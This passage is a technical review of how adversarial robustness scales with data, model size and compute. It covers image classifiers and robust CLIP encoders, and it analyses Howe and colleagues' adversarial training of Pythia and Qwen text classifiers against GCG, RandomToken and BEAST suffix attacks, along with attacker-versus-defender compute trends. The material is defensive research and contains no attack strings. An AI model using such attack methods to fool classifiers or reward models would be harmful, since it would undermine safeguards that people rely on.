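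The choice of score therefore decides which model holds the record. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses AutoAttack scores and names the MeanSparse version as the most robust. The leaderboard instead ranks models by their lowest known accuracy. *RobustBench*, which introduced the leaderboard, explains that adaptive attacks are meant to prevent new defences from being tailored to AutoAttack. By the leaderboard's measure, the 2024 record stands. None of the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compared for this threat model dates from after 2024. The best ordinary classifier in the comparison reaches 99.5% on clean images, about 6 points more than the most robust networks.

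*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) provides independent evidence that data is important. Prach and Lampert measured certified robust accuracy, the share of images that a network is mathematically guaranteed to classify correctly after any allowed change. Their networks had a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which makes such guarantees easy to compute. They trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and ran more epochs on the smaller subsets to keep compute equal. Each doubling of the data added about 5 points of certified accuracy, while extra compute alone helped less and its benefit levelled off.

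Prach and Lampert also found that their networks could fit the training images robustly, so they concluded that model size was not the current bottleneck. They expect larger models to help once the data grow by a few orders of magnitude. This agrees with the law, under which model and dataset size should both increase, but their results do not test its exponents because they used a different measure of robustness and at most 50,000 images in these runs. In Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, doubling the data from 100 million to 200 million DG images adds only about 1.2 points.

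*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that, across 36 vision models, attack success fell by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. But most of the models had no adversarial training, and the tests included random perturbations and geometric masks, so the trend is weak evidence of how much compute it takes to make a network robust to PGD.

Newer methods try to get more robustness from the same images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) trained classifiers to make their internal features resemble those of the diffusion model that generated the images. This improved clean and robust accuracy in tests with 1, 20 and 50 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) changed the last stage of existing robust networks to classify by distance and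 reported higher robustness after fine-tuning only that stage. If such gains hold at larger scales, they would change the constants in the law, and perhaps its exponents.

No one appears to have refitted the law with these methods. *Lipschitz Thinking*, an October 2026 tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues, still cites the 2024 network as the state of the art and repeats the 90% ceiling and the 10^30 FLOPs estimate. The law thus rests on one family of convolutional networks and one dataset of 32 × 32 images. Bartoldson and colleagues proposed testing it with vision transformers on ImageNet, where images are larger and real photographs are far more plentiful.

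## Billion-parameter adversarial training on ImageNet

Researchers usually train on ImageNet photographs at 224 × 224 pixels, 49 times as many as in a CIFAR-10 image. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) found early signs that model size matters more for robustness than for ordinary accuracy on ImageNet. Going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy with adversarial training, but only 0.5 points of clean accuracy with ordinary training. Robust accuracy kept rising up to 638 layers.

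In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues trained vision transformers with up to a billion parameters on more than a billion web images, using a method they call AdvXL. Their attacks can change each pixel by at most 4/255, half the limit in the CIFAR-10 experiments, so robust accuracies on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are not comparable.

### Two stages of training

AdvXL starts with a long pretraining stage that uses small images and weak attacks. By default, the images are 112 × 112 pixels and the attack takes one step. A short fine-tuning stage then uses 224 × 224 images and three-step attacks.

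Smaller images give the vision transformer fewer patches to process. With 16 × 16 pixel patches, a full-size image has 196 patches and a 112-pixel image has 49, so each pass over the smaller image takes about a quarter of the compute.

Wang, Li and colleagues tested this on ViT-B/16, a base-size model with 16-pixel patches. They used ImageNet-1K, the standard subset of 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. Pretraining covered 256 million images, counting repeats, and fine-tuning lasted 20 epochs. They measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD.

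| Pretraining images | Pretraining compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, 224 pixels | 1 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| Resized to 160 pixels | 0.5 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| Resized to 112 pixels | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Resized to 96 pixels | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |
| One block of patches kept, 75% dropped | 0.25 | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| 75% of patches dropped at random | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |

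Resizing images to 112 pixels lowered robust accuracy by 2 points, while dropping three quarters of the patches lowered it by 5 to 8. Resizing blurs fine detail but keeps the whole scene, which probably explains the difference.

The 75% cut in total compute reported for the 112-pixel setting seems to cover pretraining only. If a full-size image takes one unit of compute for each attack step and one for the training update, full-size pretraining takes 512 million units, 112-pixel pretraining takes 128 million, and fine-tuning takes about 102 million in both cases. The total falls from 614 million to 230 million, a reduction of about 63%.

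Pretraining with fewer attack steps barely changed robust accuracy after fine-tuning. It was 52.5% with one step, 52.6% with two and 52.5% with three, although three steps take twice the compute of one. The number of steps in fine-tuning mattered more, since one step gave 50.6% and three gave 52.5%. Earlier experiments showed that one-step training can collapse, but these runs evidently did not.

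After pretraining at 112 pixels, the model reached 39.3% robust accuracy. A short second stage of fine-tuning added 13.2 points. Using the same compute for more pretraining gave much worse results.

### Captions as labels

Images from the web come with captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL trains on the captions using part of CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match images with text. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves the embeddings of matching images and captions closer together.

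Wang, Li and colleagues took a text encoder from a later version of CLIP and froze it, so that only their image encoder learned. For a batch of images and captions, the probability that image i belongs with caption i is

exp(sᵢᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ)

where sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of image i and caption j, and τ is a temperature that training adjusts. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged with the corresponding term for finding the right image for each caption. The attack changes the images to raise this loss, and the image encoder learns to lower it.

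Suppose a batch has three captions, the temperature τ is 0.05, and an image of a dog has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.25 and 0.20 to the others. The correct caption then has a probability of 67%. If an attack lowers the first similarity to 0.22 and raises the second to 0.28, that probability falls to 20%. The caption serves as a class label, but the set of possible classes changes with every batch.

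The frozen text encoder adds little compute, and its size hardly affects robust accuracy. The same image model reached 62.2% with a base text encoder, 62.2% with a large one and 62.3% with a huge one.

### Robust accuracy at three model sizes

Besides ImageNet-1K, the scaling experiments used three larger datasets. ImageNet-21K has about 13 million labelled images, LAION-400M has 400 million captioned images, and DataComp-1B has about 1.3 billion. ViT-L and ViT-H are the large and huge versions of the vision transformer. After the pretraining shown in the table, every model trained on another 38.4 million full-size images with three-step attacks.

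| Model | Added dataset | Pretraining images | Image size | Pretraining attack | Compute (10^19) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 256 million | 112 | 1 step | 0.5 | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 256 million | 112 | 1 step | 1.7 | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | None | 256 million | 112 | 2 steps | 5.7 | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 112 | 1 step | 1.7 | 56.1% |
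| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 112 | 1 step | 3.4 | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 84 | 2 steps | 8.1 | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 112 | 1 step | 8.8 | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 84 | 2 steps | 38.6 | 68.2% |

On ImageNet-1K, going from ViT-B to ViT-L took 3.4 times the compute and added 2.2 points of robust accuracy. (The paper's text gives this gain as 1.8 points, which is the gain in clean accuracy.) Going from ViT-L to ViT-H took another 3.4 times the compute and added only 0.2 points. With ImageNet-21K and a longer schedule, however, ViT-H was 2.2 points more robust than ViT-L for 2.4 times the compute.

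Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that larger models need more data to reach their potential, in line with the near-equal growth of model and data in the CIFAR-10 law. Dividing each gain by the logarithm of the increase in compute puts the changes on a common scale:

| Change | Compute | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B to ViT-L on ImageNet-1K | × 3.4 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
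| ViT-L to ViT-H on ImageNet-1K | × 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| ViT-L to ViT-H with ImageNet-21K | × 2.4 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| ViT-L with ImageNet-21K, 3.1 times the pretraining images | × 2.0 | 2.2 | 7.3 |
| ViT-L from ImageNet-21K to LAION-400M, 3.2 times the images | × 2.6 | 3.9 | 9.4 |
| ViT-H from ImageNet-21K to DataComp-1B, 6.5 times the images | × 4.8 | 7.7 | 11.4 |

Using extra compute to train longer on larger datasets improved robustness more than using it to train a larger model. More varied data helped even without extra compute. ViT-L gained 1.4 points when it trained on the same number of images but some came from ImageNet-21K.

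Only the step from ViT-B to ViT-L changes model size alone. ViT-H has about twice the parameters of ViT-L, but it also uses smaller patches, 1.3 times as many per image, and a stronger pretraining attack. On ImageNet-1K, these three differences multiply compute by about 2.1, 1.3 and 1.2, for a total of 3.4. With ImageNet-21K, ViT-H was pretrained on 84-pixel images and ViT-L on 112-pixel images. At 112 pixels, ViT-H would have taken about 12 × 10^19 operations, 3.6 times as many as ViT-L rather than the actual 2.4 times.

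### Images and compute needed for the same robustness

ViT-L would need roughly 1.5 billion pretraining images to match the 60.5% robust accuracy that ViT-H reached after 789 million. This is an estimate, because none of these experiments measured how many images each model needed to reach a fixed robust accuracy. It interpolates between ViT-L's 58.3% after 789 million images and 62.2% after 2.56 billion, with the number of images on a logarithmic scale.

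ViT-L would therefore need about twice as many images as ViT-H but about 30% less total compute (5.6 × 10^19 operations versus 8.1 × 10^19). Much of the difference in compute comes from the extra attack step in ViT-H's pretraining. With one-step pretraining, ViT-H would have taken about 6.3 × 10^19 operations, close to ViT-L's total. The estimate also mixes two datasets, because ViT-L's better result came from LAION-400M. If web images are more useful than ImageNet-21K images, ViT-L would need even more ImageNet-21K images to match ViT-H.

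### How AdvXL counts compute and parameters

The compute figures follow a simpler convention than the ones used for CIFAR-10. Multiplying the number of images by the multiply-adds in one forward pass and by K + 1, where K is the number of attack steps, reproduces them closely. For ViT-L on ImageNet-1K, the calculation is:

pretraining: 256 × 10^6 × 15.2 × 10^9 × 2 ≈ 0.8 × 10^19

fine-tuning: 38.4 × 10^6 × 61.6 × 10^9 × 4 ≈ 0.9 × 10^19

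The sum matches the published 1.7 × 10^19, which excludes backward passes and counts a multiplication and an addition as one operation. Including backward passes and counting multiplications and additions separately makes every total six times larger, without changing the ratios between models.

Wang, Li and colleagues misstate some model sizes in the paper. They give 304 million parameters for ViT-H, which is the size of ViT-L. They also describe ViT-L and ViT-H as about two and four times the size of ViT-B, when the true ratios are about 3.5 and 7. A standard vision transformer has about 12 × w² parameters per layer, where w is the width of its embeddings. That gives about 85 million parameters for ViT-B (12 layers of width 768), 302 million for ViT-L (24 layers of width 1,024) and 629 million for ViT-H (32 layers of width 1,280). *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision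 Foundation Models* (2025) lists nearly the same numbers for the first two, 86 million and 304 million.

The mistake does not affect their compute figures, which are consistent only with a ViT-H of about 630 million parameters. But a curve of robustness against the published parameter counts would be too steep.

### The 71% result

For their best models, Wang, Li and colleagues added a third, very short training stage on 6.4 million images of 336 × 336 pixels. They then tested the models with AutoAttack on 5,000 ImageNet images. The table compares these models with earlier networks trained on ImageNet-1K alone.

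| Model | Parameters | Compute (10^19) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 2.4 | 76.0% | 55.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 5.3 | 78.0% | 58.5% |
| Swin-B | 88 million | 2.4 | 76.2% | 56.2% |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 5.3 | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| AdvXL ViT-H/14 | about 630 million | 39.6 | 83.9% | 69.8% |
| AdvXL ViT-g/14 | 1,013 million | 63.4 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

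ViT-g, the largest model, raised the record from 59.6% to 71.0% with 12 times the compute of Swin-L. By the fuller count, it took about 3.8 × 10^21 FLOPs, between two and three times as many as the 73.71% CIFAR-10 network. Although it trained only against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, it also set records under two other threat models, which limit the total size of the change.

The two AdvXL models in the table were trained with the same data, image sizes and attack steps, so they give another direct comparison of model size. ViT-g took 1.6 times the compute of ViT-H and scored 1.2 points higher, or 5.9 points per tenfold increase in compute. On 5,000 test images, that difference is only about 60 images.

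Liu and others trained the two pairs of earlier networks in a 2023 study, also using the same data and attack steps within each pair. Going from Swin-B to Swin-L added 3.4 points for 2.2 times the compute, and the same step in ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, added 2.7. That is about 10 and 8 points per tenfold increase in compute, well above the 4.1 for ViT-B to ViT-L. So increasing model size can still help considerably on ImageNet-1K alone, at least up to 200 million parameters and with full-size images throughout training.

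In one case, the larger model also appears to need less total compute. Singh, Croce and Hein adversarially trained two ConvNeXt networks with extra convolutional layers at the input, starting from pretrained weights. The 89-million-parameter network reached 56.3% after 320 million images, while the 198-million-parameter network reached 57.7% after 128 million, using 60% fewer images and about 10% less compute. But the compute figures exclude pretraining, which would normally take more compute for the larger network, and the smaller network may have reached 56.3% well before the end of its run.

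Wang, Li and colleagues also compared architectures under their own recipe. ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B by 1.7 points on ImageNet-1K, but ViT-L beat ConvNeXt-L by 3.7 points with LAION-400M. The best architecture in small experiments may therefore not be the best one to scale up. Their recipe did not suit Swin, because Swin's attention windows cover 7 × 7 patches and a 112-pixel image leaves only 3 × 3 in its last stage.

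They estimate that training ViT-g without their shortcuts would have taken about 20 times the compute. Their counting method gives this factor if all images are 336 × 336 and attacks take three steps, or a factor of about 9 if the images are 224 × 224.

### Adversarial pretraining of vision-language models

An image encoder that has learned from captions can recognise classes without training on their labels. It compares an image with short texts such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest, which researchers call zero-shot classification. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained a ViT-H/14 adversarially to do this. Their model, ΔCLIP, learned from DataComp-1B in three stages:

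| Stage | Images | Image size | Attack steps | Pixel limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.12 billion | 112 | 2 | 4/255 |
| 2 | 512 million | 224 | 3 | 4/255 |
| 3 | 128 million | 336 | 4 | 8/255 |

Training took about a week on a pod of Google's TPU v4 chips. Training the image encoder took about 1.2 × 10^21 operations by AdvXL's counting convention, roughly twice as many as for ViT-g. The last two stages used 11% of the images but almost half of the compute.

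ΔCLIP reached 60.0% zero-shot accuracy on attacked ImageNet images. The best earlier models in the comparison, made by briefly fine-tuning OpenAI's ordinary CLIP with adversarial training on ImageNet, reached 42.5% with a method called TeCoA and 35.4% with another called FARE. The gap was much wider on Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, where ΔCLIP reached 88.0% and FARE 12.7%. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on ImageNet overfits to its images. But the earlier models were ViT-L/14s, half the size of ΔCLIP, so this comparison alone can't separate the effects of pretraining and size.

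Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They connected several robust image encoders to a 7-billion-parameter language model using LLaVA, a system that answers questions about images and writes captions. They then attacked the images with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. CIDEr, a score for how closely captions match human-written ones, averaged 13.0 with a FARE encoder and 41.6 with an AdvXL encoder. Both encoders are ViT-Ls, so model size can't explain the gain.

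Among the AdvXL encoders, larger ones did somewhat better:

- After caption pretraining alone, ViT-L scored 41.6 and ViT-H scored 44.2. ViT-H had twice the parameters, but according to the AdvXL paper it had also seen twice as many images.
- After additional fine-tuning on ImageNet, ViT-H scored 32.9 and ViT-g scored 34.4. Accuracy at answering questions rose from 21.3% to 22.4%.

The ViT-L without ImageNet fine-tuning beat the larger ViT-g with it by 7 points, so skipping the fine-tuning made more difference than size. The fine-tuning added 13 points to ViT-B's robustness as an ImageNet classifier, but it seems to make a worse image encoder for a language model.

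Malik and colleagues conclude that training on images and text together matters more for robustness than scale alone. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because the image-only encoder they connected to LLaVA was a ViT-B trained on ImageNet, which is smaller than the AdvXL encoders and was trained on far less data. Separating the effects of scale and joint training would take an image-only encoder trained adversarially on a billion images.

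### Adversarial training of the combined model

Both groups also trained the combined model against attacks. Wang, Xie and colleagues did this for about a day and a half on 32 GPUs. With attacks of up to 8/255, accuracy on a question-answering test rose from 41.1% to 52.4%. This stage took far less compute than training ΔCLIP, but it worked only because the image encoder was already robust. The same training with an ordinary CLIP encoder made the model break down completely.

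Malik and colleagues had the same problem when they started adversarial training from ordinary CLIP. The average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the model had no robustness to their strongest attack. When they started from the AdvXL ViT-L instead, adversarial training raised the caption score under that attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and question-answering accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. Three attack steps in training worked better than one or five. Freezing the image encoder also helped, since updating it during training lowered the caption score under attack to 35.1.

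*Get RICH or Die Scaling* compared three LLaVA models with different amounts of adversarial training. The model with none was the least robust, and the one with a FARE encoder was more robust. The most robust was the model that Wang, Xie and colleagues had trained against attacks in both phases, but it also had the largest image encoder.

### Fine-tuning CLIP at two sizes

Fine-tuning makes it easier to compare model sizes, since each run is short. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) compares three methods on CLIP models of two sizes. All three fine-tune the image encoder on attacked ImageNet images but differ in how they choose the attack. TeCoA's attack moves the image's embedding away from its class label, and FARE's moves it away from the original embedding. The paper's method, QT-AFT, combines FARE's training objective with an attack that moves the embedding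 away from a detailed caption written by another model. The table shows ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 32.8% | 42.0% | 9.2 |
| FARE | 20.0% | 33.2% | 13.2 |
| QT-AFT | 19.6% | 32.3% | 12.7 |

The gains are four to six times as large as AdvXL's 2.2-point gain between the same two sizes on ImageNet-1K. The larger CLIP model probably starts with better features from its ordinary pretraining, so the same amount of fine-tuning achieves more. This would be consistent with pretraining supplying the prior knowledge that might reduce the number of examples needed. However, the TeCoA and FARE results for ViT-L come from weights that other researchers published, so those rows may also reflect differences in training.

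Robustness on other datasets rose much less. On the 12 datasets used to test both models, QT-AFT's zero-shot average was 22.6% for ViT-B and 24.7% for ViT-L, a gain of 2.1 points. The paper reports a higher average for ViT-B, 25.8%, because it includes four more datasets, for a total of 16. ViT-L's lead would be larger without one dataset of medical images, on which it scored 28.4% and ViT-B scored 44.1%.

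This recipe takes little compute relative to pretraining. Two epochs of ImageNet with ten-step attacks take as much image-encoder compute as ordinary training on 28 million images, or about 7% of a single pass through the 400 million image–caption pairs on which OpenAI trained CLIP. Both model sizes use the same recipe, so the percentage is about the same, but the larger model ends up more robust.

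*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) also found that larger CLIP encoders had better clean and robust accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning, averaged over 15 datasets. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) found that fine-tuning on image–text pairs from the web gave better robustness than fine-tuning on labelled ImageNet images, so the choice of examples can matter as well as their number.

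A larger encoder isn't always more robust when adversarial training leaves its weights unchanged. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* compared three sizes of DINOv2, a family of image encoders trained without labels, on detecting faulty products in photographs. Its defence adds small trained components to the encoder. Under attack, the smallest encoder, with 22 million parameters, scored 6 to 13 points higher than those with 86 million and 304 million at separating faulty images from normal ones. The smallest encoder is also the best choice for this task without attacks, so part of its lead may not be due to robustness.

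*Robustness Tokens* (2025) describes a defence for DINOv2 that trains ten extra input tokens against attacks, using only 1,600 ImageNet images for each of four model sizes. Training converged within a few steps. Every size used the same images, so the experiment does not measure whether larger models need fewer.

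## Adversarial training of language models from 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters

The ImageNet experiments did not establish how many attacked examples models of different sizes need to become equally robust. Howe and colleagues measured this more directly for language models by adversarially training text classifiers and testing them at intervals during training. The largest classifier was about 1,500 times the size of the smallest. Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to lower the attack success rate to a given level, but used more FLOPs to get there.

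### Models, tasks and attacks

Howe and colleagues turned Pythia models, which normally predict the next token, into classifiers by replacing the output layer with a small layer that chooses between two labels. This removes some parameters, so the smallest model, Pythia-14m, has 7.6 million parameters as a classifier, and the largest has 11.6 billion instead of 12 billion. Before adversarial training, they fine-tuned each model for three epochs on 20,000 ordinary examples of a task. They prepared Qwen2.5 models in the same way and adversarially trained those with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters.

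The table lists the six classification tasks, with the accuracy of the worst run at each size on inputs that nobody had attacked.

| Task | Question | Smallest Pythia | Largest Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Is this email spam? | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Is this film review positive? | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| PasswordMatch | Are these two strings the same? | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer? | 87.6% | 96.0% |
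| Helpful | Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful? | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | Which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless? | 59.4% | 68.8% |

Spam suits a comparison of sizes well because even the smallest model is almost always right. On Helpful and Harmless no model reaches 75%.

Howe and colleagues mainly used the GCG attack, with ten added tokens. They also used two attacks that need no gradients. RandomToken tries random ten-token strings until one works or the budget runs out. BEAST builds a 25-token string one token at a time and keeps the seven most promising versions at each step.

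### Size without adversarial training

Before adversarial training, larger models were often but not always more robust. On IMDB, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On Spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference on WordLength. In the Qwen2.5 family, size seemed to help on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam.

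Part of this is due to chance. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024) described the first version of the study, which used Pythia models of up to about a billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned models from several checkpoints saved during the last 3% of pretraining. These checkpoints should be nearly equivalent, yet the resulting classifiers differed widely in robustness. Changing the checkpoint or random seed could affect robustness more than doubling the model size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold.

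More recent models show a similar pattern. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three reward models, which score the quality of chatbot answers. The models had 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and no known adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and one attack, which inserts a sentence into the text, worked better on larger models.

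### One round of training

On Spam, each round adds 200 newly attacked emails to the training pool, including those where the attack failed. The model then trains once on a mix of 1,000 attacked and clean emails, and Howe and colleagues save a checkpoint.

The share of attacked emails rises from 20% in round 1 to its limit of 80% in round 4. From round 5, the pool holds more than 800 emails, and the procedure selects from them. It ranks the emails by the model's loss and by how recent they are, then averages the two ranks. An email whose average rank is about 140 places higher is twice as likely to be selected. Training therefore concentrates on new attacks and on those that still raise the loss.

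The language models' accuracy on clean inputs usually stayed the same or improved during adversarial training, whereas the most robust CIFAR-10 networks are less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary network.

To measure robustness, Howe and colleagues attacked 500 held-out examples, usually with 128 iterations of GCG. The strongest attack in training used half as many, so a model had to resist stronger attacks than it was trained on to do well.

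### Fewer rounds but more FLOPs

On several tasks, adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Howe and colleagues plotted the same runs against the number of rounds, total FLOPs, and FLOPs as a share of pretraining compute. The attack success rate fell in fewer rounds for larger Pythia models, but with fewer total FLOPs for smaller ones. Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern on Spam and Harmless.

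Canale put numbers on the Spam runs with the data that Howe and colleagues released. He used the eight Pythia models up to 2.6 billion parameters, with two runs for each, and set the target at an attack success rate of 10%. All 16 runs reached it. The smallest model took about 0.3% of its pretraining compute to get there and the 2.6-billion model about 0.03%. Combined with the pretraining compute of 1.8 × 10^12 × N FLOPs, these shares give approximate totals:

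| | 7.6 million parameters | 2.6 billion parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | 1.4 × 10^19 | 4.7 × 10^21 | 340 |
| Share needed for the target | 0.3% | 0.03% | 1/10 |
| Adversarial training compute | 4 × 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^18 | 34 |

The larger model thus took about 34 times as many FLOPs in total, although it needed only about a twelfth as many training examples, going by Canale's fitted line. Both FLOP totals are small compared with those for image classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 network took about a thousand times as much compute as the adversarial training of the 2.6-billion-parameter model.

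Howe and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the saving in examples would matter most if people had to write the attacks, as in human red-teaming. Nobody has repeated the experiment with attacks written by people, though, and they might need more time to write each successful attack against a larger model.

### An attack schedule that depends on model size

The models did not all train under the same conditions. As a model becomes robust, an attack of fixed strength stops finding inputs that fool it, so Howe and colleagues made the attack stronger from round to round. In round r of R, the number of GCG iterations is

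k = 8 + 56 × r/R

To keep compute similar across model sizes, they set R to 8 for a one-billion-parameter model and scaled it inversely with size, keeping it between 5 and 60. The attack therefore strengthened much faster for larger models.

In round 3, the largest model trains on examples from attacks of 8 + 56 × 3/5 ≈ 42 iterations, and the smallest on examples from attacks of 8 + 56 × 3/60 ≈ 11. The smallest model doesn't train on examples from 42-iteration attacks until round 36.

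| Parameters | Total rounds | Iterations in round 1 | Iterations in round 3 | Iterations in round 5 | Sum over five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 million | 60 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 54 |
| 1 billion | 8 | 15 | 29 | 43 | 145 |
| 11.6 billion | 5 | 19 | 42 | 64 | 208 |

After five rounds, the largest model has trained on attacks found with nearly four times as much search as those used to train the smallest. A plot against rounds does not show this difference, so if models learn more from stronger attacks, it overstates how many fewer examples a large model needs.

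The effect on total FLOPs is harder to predict. An 11-iteration attack takes about a quarter as much search as a 42-iteration one. If a model gains less than a quarter as much robustness from it, the slow schedule wastes the small models' compute, and they would look better under a faster one. If the gain is larger than that, the slow schedule saves them compute. Canale thinks waste is more likely. Some evidence for this is that models of any size trained on RandomToken, a much weaker attack, never got GCG's success rate below 15%. But random strings differ from GCG strings in kind as well as in strength, and in the ImageNet experiments, weak attacks during most of the training did no harm as long as stronger ones followed at the end.

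The limits on the number of rounds also made compute less equal across model sizes than intended. Sixty rounds on a model with 7.6 million parameters take far less compute than five on one with 11.6 billion, and over a whole run the largest model used more than a hundred times as many FLOPs as the smallest. This affects any comparison of the models at the end of training, but does not bias a comparison at a fixed target that both models reach.

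The cleanest test would give every model size the same attack in a given round. The four smallest Pythia models, up to 124 million parameters, all had 60 rounds and so the same schedule, but Canale found this range of sizes too narrow to draw a conclusion.

### Head starts and rates of improvement

The first version of the study provides better evidence, because it trained models against GCG at a constant ten iterations. Its largest model had about a billion parameters. On IMDB, 30-iteration GCG still had a success rate of around 50% against the smaller models after ten rounds of adversarial training. Its success rate against the larger models fell to 50% after three rounds and was below 20% after ten. So larger models can need fewer rounds even when the attack doesn't strengthen faster for them.

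Those results provide little evidence about compute efficiency. A larger model that needs three rounds instead of ten uses fewer FLOPs only if it is less than about three times the size of the smaller model, and the models in that experiment differed in size by up to a factor of 130. In 2024 Howe and colleagues noted that they had not yet tested compute efficiency.

The 2024 version reported that larger models learned faster and levelled off at a higher robustness. The 2025 version claims a smaller benefit from size. It concludes that models of all sizes improve at similar rates, so a large model that starts with an advantage keeps it through adversarial training but does not extend it.

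A head start is enough to explain both this result and the finding that large models need fewer rounds, though the two may seem to conflict. Howe and colleagues plot success rates on a logit scale, on which equal distances mean equal changes in the odds. A success rate of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 for the attacker, 50% means even odds, and 10% means 1 to 9. If every round divides the odds by 3, whatever the size of the model, a small model that starts at 90% needs two rounds to reach 50% and two more to reach 10%. A large model that starts at 50% reaches 10% in two rounds. The large model needs half as many examples, even though each example improves both models equally.

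Measuring attack success in odds rather than percentage points can change which of two models seems to learn faster. If the attack success rate falls from 99% to 90% on one model and from 50% to 8% on another, the attacker's odds of success fall by a factor of about 11 in both cases, but the second model's rate falls by almost five times as many percentage points.

A head start in robustness can't be the whole explanation on every task. On Spam, the 6.7-billion-parameter model was easier to fool than the 124-million-parameter one before adversarial training, at least with ten iterations of GCG. If a larger model that starts out less robust still reaches the target in fewer rounds, it must have learned faster or benefited from training on stronger attacks. The published runs can't separate these explanations.

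The claim about final robustness has also weakened. In 2024, models plateaued at different levels in runs of 30 rounds, but the small ones might have needed longer. With up to 60 rounds and an attack that grew stronger, even the model with 7.6 million parameters got below 10% on Spam.

Another result reversed between the 2024 and 2025 versions. In 2024, training on RandomToken seemed to protect only the larger models against GCG. In 2025, the small models gained most, with attack success rates falling from above 95% to below 75%. Howe and colleagues suspect that a simple lesson, such as expecting odd tokens at the end of an email, is enough to lower the attack success rate on a very vulnerable model from nearly 100%, while a model that already resists half of the attacks has to learn something subtler. Training on GCG, by contrast, protected models of all sizes against the weaker BEAST attack.

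### The balance of attack and defense compute

An attacker can also add compute. On most tasks, with GCG, the attacker's odds of success rise smoothly with the compute C for each attack:

log₁₀( p / (1 − p) ) = a × log₁₀(C) + b

Here *p* is the attack success rate, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. If *a* is 0.5, using 100 times as much compute multiplies the odds of success by 10, which would raise a 2% success rate to 17%. In the Pythia family, *a* tends to be somewhat lower for larger models on Spam, IMDB, Helpful and Harmless, so attackers gain less from additional compute. The value of *a* hardly depends on model size on the two tasks that compare strings.

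To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues took checkpoints with different amounts of adversarial training and estimated how much compute GCG needs to succeed on 2% of inputs. On logarithmic axes, the attacker's compute A rises with the defender's compute D roughly along a straight line, which corresponds to

A = c × D^s

At every model size studied, the slope s was below 1, so doubling the compute for adversarial training less than doubles the compute an attacker needs for each attack. With a slope of 0.5, the attacker would need only 41% more, and the defender would have to quadruple training compute to double the compute needed for an attack. The attacker therefore gains if both sides keep doubling their compute against the same model.

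However, for a given amount of defense compute, the larger models generally take more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues infer that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it.

Some of this improvement would occur even if larger models were no harder to fool. Suppose a model has m times the parameters but responds to each round of training and each GCG iteration exactly as the smaller one does. Both A and D are then m times larger, and the relation becomes

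A = c × m^(1−s) × D^s

With a slope of 0.5, a model 100 times as large takes ten times as much compute to attack at the same D, purely because it takes more compute to run. Measuring attack and adversarial training compute as shares of pretraining compute removes this effect for Pythia. Howe and colleagues compared models this way after adversarial training that used, by their count, 0.001% of each model's pretraining compute. The larger models in both families were still harder to attack. On Spam, the success rate of an attack using a millionth of the pretraining compute fell from about 50% before this training to less than 10% after it.

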